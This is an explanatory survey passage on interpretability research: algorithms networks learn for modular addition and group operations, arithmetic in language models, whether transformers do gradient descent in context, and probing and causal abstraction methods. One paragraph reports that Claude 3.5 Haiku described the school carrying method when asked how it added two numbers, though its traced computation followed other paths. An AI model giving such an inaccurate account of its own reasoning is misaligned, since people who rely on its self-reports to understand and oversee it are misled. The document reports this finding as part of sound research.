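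Many of their networks fitted neither description. Both algorithms require embeddings that form circles, and only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task had them. Among networks with two, three or four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the networks without circles had embeddings that formed lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of these networks for later work.

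Their tests also don't check every step of the Pizza. They proved that any symmetric sum of sines and cosines of the two input angles contains a factor that depends on the difference between the angles, so they treated the pattern in the scores as the Pizza's defining feature, rather than any particular way of computing that pattern. A low distance irrelevance therefore suggests that a network adds its embeddings early on, but the network could then process the sum in several ways.

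### Whether the Clock networks use the Clock

Two years later, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argued that networks with learned attention do not use the Clock. They examined the totals that units compute just after the attention layer, before negative totals are set to zero, and studied units with the same frequency together. These totals should place every pair of numbers on the rim of a circle if the network has already added the angles, as in the Clock, but spread the pairs over a disc if it has averaged the embeddings.

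They downloaded the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, including the one labelled Clock. Both networks showed the disc.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues explain this with a simple model of a unit. Its total is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are fixed angles that the unit has learned. If φ and ψ are equal in every unit, the units together encode the midpoint and nothing else. If φ and ψ are unrelated, the units keep the positions of a and b separately, which takes four numbers instead of two. In neither case do they encode only the angle of a + b, as the Clock requires.

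A unit with equal angles responds most strongly to some pair in which a = b. Researchers therefore trained 703 networks of each of four types and recorded which pair each unit responded to most. In both kinds of transformer, these pairs were mostly at or near a = b. The distributions of these pairs in the two kinds of transformer were 0.03 apart on a standard measure of distance, but they were 0.17 and 0.20 from the distribution in a network that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together.

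This is strong evidence that networks with learned attention largely average the embeddings, but the two kinds of network are not identical. The small difference between them was statistically significant, and on gradient symmetricity they were 0.78 apart, although the values for individual networks overlapped. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report that a few units in the networks with learned attention contain a term that depends directly on a + b, and they describe attention there as a weak form of the multiplication the Clock needs. These networks seem to do mostly what the Pizza does and a little of what the Clock does.

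### Networks that combine rearrangements

A similar dispute arose over a more general task. A *group* is a set of things with a rule for combining any two of them into a third, subject to a few conditions. The numbers from 0 to p − 1 form a group under modular addition. The 120 ways of rearranging five items also form a group, called S₅, in which combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. A network can learn to take two rearrangements, x and y, and output their combination.

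Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that networks do this with *representation theory*, a branch of mathematics that describes the elements of a group as matrices, or grids of numbers. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined element. In their algorithm, the network does the following:

1. It turns x and y into matrices.
2. It multiplies the matrices to get the matrix for the combination.
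3. It scores each candidate z by undoing z after the combination and adding up the diagonal of the resulting matrix.

One way to describe S₅ uses 4×4 matrices, and the score is then the number of items left in their original places, minus 1. The right answer leaves all five items in place and scores 4, while a wrong answer leaves at most three and scores at most 2. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, so the algorithm is the Clock.

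In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander and colleagues recreated this set-up exactly for S₅ and for rearrangements of six items, but reached different conclusions. A *coset* is a particular kind of subset of a group, such as the 24 rearrangements in S₅ that move item 1 to place 3. Suppose y comes first and moves item 1 to place 4. The combination moves item 1 to place 3 only if x then moves whatever is in place 4 to place 3. In their account, a unit receives one number that depends on where y moves item 1, and another that depends on the place from which x moves an item to place 3. The two numbers cancel if these places are the same. Otherwise, the unit becomes active and raises the scores of all answers outside the coset. Many such units together rule out every answer except the right one, without any unit having to multiply matrices.

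Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, examined each side's evidence. Chughtai and colleagues had correctly observed that the weights of each unit are combinations of the entries of one kind of matrix, but they had not worked out how the units could multiply two matrices, so the central step of their algorithm was a guess. Stander and colleagues were also right that the weights are nearly constant on cosets, but many sets of weights have this property, and with some of them the network would give wrong answers.

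Stander and colleagues had also intervened on their network, and the results agreed with the coset account. Wu and colleagues made the same interventions on a network to which that account could not apply, and the results went in the same direction. Different results could have counted against the account, but the actual results were only weak evidence for it.

Wu and colleagues found that every network they examined had both properties. A unit has both only if its weights come from a small set of vectors that the matrices map only to one another. For the matrices with four rows, the smallest such set has five evenly spaced vectors. The network needs a unit for each pair of vectors, so it needs 25 units.

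This explained why networks learn one of S₅'s two descriptions by four-row matrices much more often than the other, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The less common description needs at least ten vectors and therefore 100 units. Wu and colleagues also turned the accounts into proofs of a network's minimum accuracy. Proofs based on their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, while those based on the coset account guaranteed nothing for any of them. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks.

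Both earlier groups found a real property of individual units and mistakenly inferred a whole algorithm from it, although other algorithms would also have given the units that property.

### Addition in language models

Language models learn to add from ordinary text, and researchers have described their methods in several ways. Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that the units that matter for arithmetic each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range or a number that leaves a certain remainder when divided. Each unit raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern, and the right answer gets the highest score. They called this a "bag of heuristics" because the patterns do not form a sequence of steps like those taught in school.

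Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three medium-sized models and found that they represent numbers on a kind of helix. One coordinate increases steadily with the number, while others trace circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. They proposed that the models use the Clock to turn the helix positions of a and b into the position of a + b. They supported this with interventions, but did not establish exactly how the layers carry out the conversion. The work on modular addition shows that a claim to have found the Clock depends on this step.

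*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that the language model Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition even for cyclic quantities such as hours. When Llama works out that four hours after 18:00 is 22:00, its addition units are strongly active for circles of 2, 5, 10 and 20. Six units handle the circle of 5, and their combined output points roughly towards the starting hour plus the number of hours added, modulo 5. Someone who knew only that the task was cyclic and that the answers were right could easily have concluded, wrongly, that Llama puts the hours on a circle of 24.

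*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, traces how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Two paths run in parallel. One estimates the sum roughly, and the other works out its last digit from the last digits 6 and 9. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, a last digit of 5 leaves only 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school, which adds the ones, carries the one and then adds the tens. The model had presumably learned this explanation from human-written text and learned its own way of adding separately. The explanation is part of the model's behaviour, and it matches an algorithm that the traced paths do not follow.

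These accounts may overlap despite their different names. A unit that responds whenever the sum ends in 5 fits both a simple pattern and a wave that repeats every ten numbers, so one researcher could list it as a heuristic and another as part of a helix. To show that the accounts conflict, researchers would have to find an intervention for which they predict different answers and test it on the same model. So far, the accounts come partly from different models and methods.

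### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a single algorithm, which they model on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about remainders. Suppose we want a number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists. Since 91 is 7 × 13, any two such remainders determine exactly one number in that range.

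A prime such as 59 has no factors to use in this way. McCracken and colleagues therefore describe each unit as picking out an *approximate coset*, a set of numbers that lie close together on the circle for one frequency. Each frequency narrows down the answer, and several together determine it. The researchers call this an *abstract algorithm*, a template that leaves the details open. They compare it to breadth-first search, which explores a network of points by visiting all the neighbours of a point before going further out. Programmers consider breadth-first search one algorithm, whichever data structure they use to write it.

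McCracken and colleagues arrived at this template after a stricter idea failed. They had expected networks to use the exact theorem whenever p has suitable factors, but the networks often learned only one frequency that fitted, along with others that did not. The template is looser but still testable. It implies that the number of frequencies should grow in proportion to the logarithm of p, which they confirmed for both kinds of transformer. It also excludes some networks that add correctly. Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned embeddings use about p/2 frequencies, far more than the template needs.

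The disagreement is partly factual. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues claim that the networks labelled Clock average their embeddings, which anyone can check by measuring activations. The rest of the disagreement is about how much two procedures must have in common to count as the same algorithm.

| What two procedures must share | The Clock and the Pizza |
|---|---|
| The same answers | One algorithm |
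| The same template, in which several frequencies narrow down the answer | One algorithm |
| The same intermediate values | Two, since one computes a point on the rim and the other a midpoint |
| The same basic operations | Two, and each way of processing the midpoint is a further algorithm |

Strong equivalence, which concerns steps as well as outputs, belongs in the lower half of the table. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues sometimes use a looser standard. They suggest that their four types of network all share one solution because each maps the positions of a and b to the position of a + b, though through different intermediate values. But this mapping is just modular addition with the numbers drawn on circles. By this standard, 2x+2 and 2(x+1) would also be the same algorithm.

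A standard for what counts as the same algorithm can also be too strict. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks without attention whose weights resemble square waves, which jump between two values, instead of smooth sine waves. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) finds that a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one after another, also depends on a few frequencies to add accurately. If every such difference made a new algorithm, nearly every trained network would have its own, and naming it would tell us little about any other network.

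*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a way to compare two networks without naming an algorithm. It treats two algorithms as equivalent if the networks that could implement them are equivalent, and tests this by measuring how similar the networks' internal representations are. This could show that two networks work alike before anyone understands either of them. Researchers still have to choose a standard for which differences between representations matter.

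A researcher can make that choice by asking what the description is for. McCracken and colleagues' template is enough to predict roughly how many frequencies a network will learn for a larger p, but not how damage will affect the network. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the network with fixed attention, its accuracy fell to 33%, and its errors depended on the difference between a and b. With three circles it reached 91%, while the network with learned attention still got every answer right. The template covers both networks, but predicting which sums each would get wrong requires a description that includes the midpoint.

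## Whether transformers perform gradient descent on the examples in a prompt

A network trained on modular addition has one task, but a language model can pick up new ones from its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Given "1 gives 2, 2 gives 4, 3 gives", it will probably answer 6. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) defines it for prompts that list inputs with their outputs under some unknown function and end with an input whose output the model must predict. The paper notes that, on the surface, this is no different from a standard learning algorithm, which also takes in examples and returns predictions.

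In late 2022 two groups suggested which learning algorithm transformers might apply to the examples in a prompt. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, hypothesised that it was gradient descent. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, investigated the broader idea that transformers implement standard learning algorithms, with gradient descent as one candidate. Both groups meant a process that runs while the trained network reads a prompt and that adjusts a much smaller *implicit model* encoded in the activations, rather than the gradient descent that engineers use to train the network.

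The proposal that transformers perform gradient descent on the examples in a prompt could mean that some setting of a transformer's weights would make it do this, that training produces such weights in small transformers, or that large language models do this. The evidence for these claims differs a great deal.

### One gradient step in one attention layer

Both groups studied linear regression. In its simplest form, the model predicts wx for an input x, and the task is to find the weight w from examples. For N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), the error is

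L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

where Σ means adding up over the examples. If each input is a list of numbers, w is a list of the same length, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The slope of the error is

(1/N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

A step of gradient descent subtracts η times this slope from w, where η is the step size. If w starts at zero, one step changes it to (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for a new input x is then

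(η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.1, the step gives w = 0.05 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 0.5. The prediction for the new input 3 is therefore 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

Von Oswald and colleagues showed that an attention layer can compute the same expression if it uses *linear attention*, which skips the step that turns scores into shares adding up to one. Each example's input and output share one position. The layer scores each example by multiplying its input by the new input, which gives 3 and 6. It then multiplies each score by that example's output, adds the results to get 2×3 + 4×6 = 30, and scales the total by 0.05. The prediction is again 1.5.

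The right answer is 6, so the prediction after one step of this size is still much too low. The layer also subtracts from each example's output the part that the first step already predicts, so the outputs 2 and 4 become 1.5 and 3. In this construction, the layers change the data instead of the weight. A second such layer then adds 0.05 × (1.5×3 + 3×6) = 1.125, for a total of 2.625, which is exactly the prediction that two steps of gradient descent give.

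### Other names for the same expression

A textbook program for gradient descent would compute w = 0.5 and then multiply it by 3. The attention layer, as just described, computes the scores 3 and 6 and never computes 0.5. A programmer could rearrange linear attention to add up yᵢxᵢ before using the new input, without changing the outputs. So the intermediate values depend on how one groups the multiplications.

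The expression is also a weighted sum of the known outputs, with more weight on examples whose inputs better match the new one. Statisticians call this *kernel smoothing*, and the function that measures the match is the *kernel*. In an appendix, von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that one gradient step through an attention layer is equivalent to kernel smoothing. They consider this description limited because it covers only a single layer, whereas several layers can repeatedly correct the remaining errors.

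*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) arrives at the expression by a third route, which doesn't involve an error or a slope. One of its baselines estimates w by averaging the values yᵢxᵢ, then multiplies the estimate by the new input, which is the formula above with η = 1. This estimate is sensible for the paper's test data because the input numbers are independent with a mean of zero and a variance of one, so the average of yᵢxᵢ approaches w as the number of examples grows.

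The descriptions "one step of gradient descent", "kernel smoothing" and "averaging" fit a network that computes (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x) equally well. Even an exact match between the network's predictions and this formula doesn't favour one description over the others.

### What a transformer can implement

The construction proves that a transformer with linear attention can perform gradient descent on a regression problem. Akyürek and colleagues proved a similar result for ordinary transformers. They showed that a single layer can copy numbers between positions, multiply them, divide them, or add them with fixed weights. They then chained these operations into a gradient step on one example. The number of layers per step doesn't grow with the size of the problem.

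They proved in the same way that a transformer can carry out *ridge regression*, which calculates the best weights with a penalty on large ones. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) later proved the same for a form of Newton's method in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*. Since transformers can implement all these methods, the proofs can't show which one a given transformer uses.

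They also don't show that training would find the required weights. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) makes this point, then takes up the question for linear attention. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), it finds that a transformer with the best possible weights performs one step of *preconditioned* gradient descent, which rescales the slope so that some directions get larger steps than others. With several layers, each can perform one step.

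### What small trained transformers do

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on random regression problems, each with ten examples and ten input numbers per example. They chose the best step size for their construction, then compared it with the trained layer on 10,000 new problems. The two agreed almost perfectly, both in their predictions and in how those predictions responded to small changes in the new input. They measured the distance between the predictions, and both the distance and the *cosine similarity* between the responses. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

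The researchers recognised that the trained layer could behave like gradient descent while using a different algorithm, so they compared its weights with weights constructed to implement gradient descent. After they corrected for an arbitrary scaling, the two sets visibly matched, and a network using their average had the same error as one using either set. The trained layer and gradient descent also got worse at the same rate when the inputs were larger than any in training.

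We know almost exactly what this network computes, but a single linear attention layer can't compute much else that is useful for regression. Fu and colleagues cite a proof that a gradient step is among the best things such a layer can do. We would expect training to produce this expression whatever we call it, so the match gives little reason to call it "gradient descent" rather than "kernel smoothing".

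Deeper networks are a better test, and plain gradient descent did not match them. Networks with several linear attention layers generally did better than the same number of gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs before each step to make the error easier to reduce. For two layers with shared weights, GD++ needed one extra number, and averaging the weights still worked. For five layers with separate weights, it needed ten extra numbers, and although the predictions again matched almost perfectly, averaging the weights increased the error. The evidence for GD++ in the five-layer network is therefore mainly that its outputs match after some fitting.

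Akyürek and colleagues trained ordinary transformers, with the usual shares, on problems with eight input numbers and up to 40 examples. They used two measures of similarity:

- the squared difference between the network's predictions and an algorithm's
- the squared difference between the weights that each set of predictions implies, which they found by fitting a linear model to the predictions

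The best network had 16 layers and matched *ordinary least squares*, the method that finds the weights with the smallest total squared error. The squared difference between the two was below 0.01, while one step of gradient descent matched the network much less closely. With fewer than eight examples, many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the network, like least squares, used the smallest. When the outputs were noisy, the network best matched ridge regression with the optimal penalty for that amount of noise.

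The closest match also depended on depth. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though still not close to it. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. Akyürek and colleagues' trained networks therefore support gradient descent less than their proof does.

Matching least squares doesn't rule out gradient descent either, because gradient descent ends at the same smallest weights that least squares picks if it starts from zero and runs for long enough. Akyürek and colleagues also trained probes, which recovered Σ yᵢxᵢ from around layer 7 and the least-squares weights from around layer 12. One would expect both if the network reaches its answer in stages, but gradient descent, ridge regression and Newton's method all use Σ yᵢxᵢ.

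### Newton's method as a rival

Fu and colleagues asked how fast a transformer's predictions improve from layer to layer. They trained a 12-layer network of the same type as GPT-2, an early language model, on problems with 20 input numbers and up to 40 examples. To get a prediction from every layer, they retrained the network's final readout on each layer's activations.

They compared these predictions with gradient descent and with *iterative Newton's method*. Gradient descent uses only the slope of the error. Newton's method is a *second-order* method, which means it also uses how the slope changes. In our example, the best weight is Σ yᵢxᵢ divided by Σ xᵢ², or 10/5 = 2. Iterative Newton's method approximates this division by starting with a small number M and repeatedly replacing it with 2M − 5M². At each step, its estimate of w is 10M. If M starts at 0.05, the estimates are 0.5, 0.875,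 1.37 and so on.

| Newton iterations | Gradient steps that give the same estimate | Prediction for an input of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.63 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.10 |
| 3 | 8 | 5.40 |
| 4 | 16 | 5.94 |
| 5 | 32 | 6.00 |

Each additional iteration of Newton's method here doubles the number of gradient descent steps needed to reach the same prediction. Both methods make every prediction in the table, so a single prediction can't show which one produced it. We can distinguish them by the number of steps each takes between predictions, because a network has a limited number of layers.

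For each layer, Fu and colleagues found the number of iterations of Newton's method and of gradient descent whose errors had the highest cosine similarity to the layer's. They repeated this with the weights implied by the predictions. From the third layer to the ninth, each layer added about three iterations of Newton's method. The matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

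They then made the problems harder for gradient descent. The inputs had a variance of 100 in half of their directions and 1 in the other half. The loss is steep in the high-variance directions and shallow in the others, so a step size that suits the steep directions is far too small for the shallow ones. For example, a step size of 0.01 removes all of the error in a steep direction in one step, but only 1% of the error in a shallow one. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps on these problems. The transformer still matched Newton's method after 21 iterations, as it had on the easier problems.

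This is strong evidence against one plain gradient step per layer. It is weaker evidence for Newton's method in particular, because BFGS, which also uses curvature, matched the layers' progress in a similar way. Fu and colleagues don't claim that the network implements Newton's method. The trained network also doesn't follow their construction, which uses one layer per iteration and eight more for preparation and readout, so twelve layers would allow only four iterations.

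A single measure can mislead. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads its input one item at a time and has limited memory, on the same task. Its average error was similar to that of Newton's method after five iterations. But the LSTM was more accurate on recent examples than on early ones, whereas five iterations of Newton's method treat them alike. This bias is typical of *online* gradient descent, which takes a step on each example as it arrives.

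Fu and colleagues report that Max Vladymyrov, one of von Oswald's co-authors, and others later found a variant of gradient descent that mimics iterative Newton's method and improves as fast. Supporters of gradient descent can use this variant to answer the Newton result, but Fu and colleagues take it as support for their own claim because it behaves like a second-order method. Both sides can agree about what such a network computes and still disagree about whether to call it gradient descent.

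### Large language models

The networks above learned from prompts made up entirely of regression examples, whereas language models learn to predict the next word of ordinary text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that results about those networks don't carry over to language models. They say that showing a transformer can simulate gradient descent does not show that real models do.

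Shen and colleagues also object to the constructed weights. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, which has about seven billion weights, von Oswald and colleagues' construction would set more than 99.99% of the weights that produce attention scores to zero, and LLaMA has far fewer weights near zero. Von Oswald and colleagues had already weakened this objection by pointing out that only certain products of their weight matrices matter, so different matrices with few zeros could do the same computation. A more serious difficulty is that the construction divides by the number of examples, and Shen and colleagues see no explanation of how fixed weights would adapt when that number changes.

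In 2023, Dai and colleagues made the most direct claim about language models. They gave a GPT-type model examples in the prompt and, separately, used gradient descent on the same examples to change the model's own weights. They reported that the two methods had similar effects on the model's activations in six text-classification tasks. Deutch, Magar and colleagues re-examined this result with a 1.3-billion-weight model in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023).

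One of Dai and colleagues' measures used cosine similarity to compare how the two methods changed the output of each attention layer. They rescaled all outputs to the same length before subtracting the original output. Deutch and colleagues proved that this rescaling can make unrelated changes look similar. For example, two random changes of a certain size get a score of 0.25 instead of 0. Without the rescaling, the average score fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

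A second measure compared the two methods' attention scores. Since both methods start from the same model, these scores will be similar even if the changes each method makes to them have nothing in common. When Deutch and colleagues compared only the changes in attention scores, the average similarity fell from 0.435 to 0.267.

They then ran the corrected comparison on a model with random weights, which cannot learn from examples in its prompt.

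| Dataset | Attention outputs, trained | Attention outputs, untrained | Attention scores, trained | Attention scores, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The untrained model matched or exceeded the trained model in similarity of attention outputs on four of the five datasets, so that similarity can't be a sign of a learned algorithm. The trained model showed greater similarity in attention scores on three datasets, by a wide margin on SST5. Some similarity may therefore come from training, but it is modest.

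Deutch and colleagues also identified a reason to expect a mismatch. When a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, whereas the change gradient descent makes to a layer's weights also depends on later layers. To remove this dependence, they designed a version of gradient descent in which each layer makes its own prediction and learns from its own error. This version raised the averages to 0.167 for outputs and 0.336 for scores, but they caution that the improvement may have an unrelated cause, such as the larger size of the changes.

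The order of the examples provides another test. Standard gradient descent averages over all examples, so their order makes no difference, but language models' answers often change when the examples are reordered. Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent can take the examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues' version did. Shen and colleagues had already tested two common variants that can depend on order, SGD and Adam. Across ten orderings of eight news-classification examples, LLaMA's answers varied considerably more when the examples were in the prompt than when the model was trained on them with either variant.

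Gradient descent on an implicit model could still give predictions that depend on the order of the examples. A model that writes text can't use later examples when it processes an earlier one. If several of von Oswald and colleagues' layers ran under this restriction, they would correct early and late examples differently.

Shen and colleagues also compared LLaMA's answers after learning from a prompt with its answers after gradient descent, using four datasets and one to eight examples. They measured accuracy, the overlap between the ten likeliest next tokens, and a version of this overlap that accounts for the tokens' probabilities. The two methods differed on all three measures. LLaMA's answers were more similar between two orderings of the same prompt than between a prompt and gradient descent. Gradient descent also had poor accuracy with eight examples, reaching 42% on the news dataset,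 compared with 69% with 512 examples.

These results count against the idea that a prompt has the same effect as training the whole model on its examples. They are weaker evidence about whether a prompt trains an implicit model inside the network. Shen and colleagues tried to imitate an implicit model by training only part of a single layer, but they could not search every part of LLaMA. They trained for 200 passes through the examples, which could produce quite different answers from a few gradient steps inside the network. They also concede that the claim they tested, which covers every pretrained model and every well-defined task, may be too strong.

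### The question in 2025 and 2026

Von Oswald and colleagues expected their results on linear attention to explain only a limited part of the complex process in language models. They found that one layer of ordinary attention could not match a gradient step, and our example suggests why. Ordinary attention turns the scores 3 and 6 into shares of about 5% and 95%, so the weighted average of the outputs 2 and 4 is 3.9. Without further scaling, the average cannot exceed 4, but the right answer is 6. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that a second set of attention scores can roughly correct for this.

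Later work has broadened what counts as gradient descent. Deutch and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Cheng and others for attention with a general kernel K, in which the best procedure changes the predictions directly instead of changing any weights. If f(x) is the current prediction for x, each step adds an amount proportional to

Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) K(xᵢ, x)

Each step of kernel gradient descent corrects the prediction f(x) by the sum of the examples' remaining errors, weighted by K(xᵢ, x), which measures how well each example xᵢ matches x. If f starts at zero and K(xᵢ, x) is xᵢ·x, the first step computes the same expression as a linear attention layer. This procedure is both gradient descent and repeated kernel smoothing, so a transformer with more layers may still fit both descriptions. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) combines them in its subtitle, which proposes that transformers "may learn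 to classify in-context by kernel gradient descent".

The claim is still a hypothesis for large language models. *Context Collapse*, from January 2026, presents gradient descent as one of several theoretical accounts of in-context learning. Another is that a transformer averages over the hypotheses that fit its prompt. Shen and colleagues also suggest that a language model may recognise a task it learned in training. A model trained on many lists of doubled numbers could answer 6 after "1 gives 2, 2 gives 4, 3 gives" without fitting a weight to the two examples.

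## Matching activations and interventions

Researchers can look for an algorithm's intermediate variables in a language model's activations to find out whether the model fits a weight to the examples in its prompt or recognises a familiar task. They can try to read a variable with a probe, or replace some activations in an interchange intervention. The intervention is the stronger test, but a network can pass it even if it does not normally compute the variable.

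### Reading variables with probes

To train a probe, researchers run the network on many inputs and record its activations at one place. They label each recording with the value the variable should have for that input. A program then adjusts the probe's weights until its predictions fit the labels, without changing the network's weights. Finally, the researchers test the probe on new inputs.

The simplest kind, a *linear* probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The four-digit network described earlier outputs 1 if (x₁=x₂)=(x₃=x₄) and 0 otherwise. A linear probe that adds the activations of its first pair of hidden units gets 0 if the first two digits are equal and 1 if they differ. No linear probe can do this from x₁ and x₂ directly, because no weighted sum is low for both 0,0 and 1,1 but high for both 0,1 and 1,0. The probe's success on the hidden units is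 therefore a sign that the network has partly computed whether the digits are equal.

A probe with its own hidden layer could compare the raw digits itself, so it would be accurate even on the network's input, before the network had computed anything.

A probe may read a variable that has no effect on the output. Suppose we give the four-digit network an extra unit that copies x₁, and set all the unit's outgoing weights to zero. A probe would read x₁ from this unit perfectly, but deleting the unit would never change an answer. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) examined whether accurate probing means that a variable is relevant to a model's task. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites their work for an example in a language model that makes verbs agree with singular or plural subjects. The model's activations can also separate sentences by the subject's gender, which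 is irrelevant to that task.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to estimate how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They trained probes on activations from ELMo, an early language model, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a *control task*, in which each word in the vocabulary has a random tag that stays the same in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

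| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe was only slightly more accurate than the linear one on parts of speech but far better at memorising random tags, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on the first layer simply because words are easier to identify from it.

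*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but criticises this control task. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy there is pure memorisation, so the task may be too unlike language to be a fair comparison.

Researchers still use control tasks, but now adapt them to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting a language model's activations from a point in its written reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did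 better on the real labels, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, high selectivity indicates that the activations encode the property. But a highly selective probe could still be reading something like our unused copy of x₁, because a control task doesn't test what the rest of the network does with the activations.

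### Causal abstraction

An interchange intervention can show whether later layers use a variable. Researchers run the network on one input, the *base*, and replace some of its activations with those from another input, the *source*.

For the four-digit circuit, let the base be 1,1,0,1. Its first two digits are equal and its last two are not, so the output is 0. Let the source be 0,0,1,1, whose last two digits are equal. If we replace the base's result for the second comparison with the source's, both results are "equal" and the output should change from 0 to 1.

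We replace the activations of the network's second pair of units. Let A be the sum of the first pair's activations and B the sum of the second pair's. Suppose the later layers compute |A − B| − 0.9A − 0.9B, and the answer is 1 if this is zero or negative.

| Run | First pair | Second pair | Final number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 1,1,0,1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Source 0,0,1,1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
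| Base with the source's second pair | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network's answer matches the circuit's, but this swap is an easy test because it leaves the hidden layer exactly as it was for the source. The base 1,0,0,1 gives a harder test. Neither of its pairs is equal, so its answer is 1, the same as the source's. After the swap, only the second pair counts as equal, so the circuit predicts 0. In the network, A is 1 and B is 0, the final number is 0.1, and the answer is 0. Since both original answers were 1, the network couldn't have produced this 0 by copying either of them.

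Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define the general relation that such swaps test. It depends on an alignment map, which has two parts. The first assigns a separate group of units to each variable in the algorithm, and may leave some units out. The second translates each group's activations into values of its variable. If τ is this translation, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when, for every input and every intervention that has a counterpart in the algorithm,

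τ(network after the intervention) = algorithm after the translated intervention

Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues show that any alignment map amounts to three simplifications. To get the circuit from our network, we first ignore the second hidden layer, then treat each pair of units in the first hidden layer as one variable. Finally, we merge each variable's values 1,0 and 0,1, so that both mean "different", while 0,0 means "equal".

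Networks trained on complicated tasks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. Our circuit has 16 inputs, so each comparison has 256 combinations of base and source. If the network matched the prediction in 192 of them, its accuracy would be 75%. Geiger and colleagues built a larger network that compares three shapes instead of two digits. It has 81 inputs and 6,561 combinations for each comparison, and they verified that its output matches the prediction in all of them.

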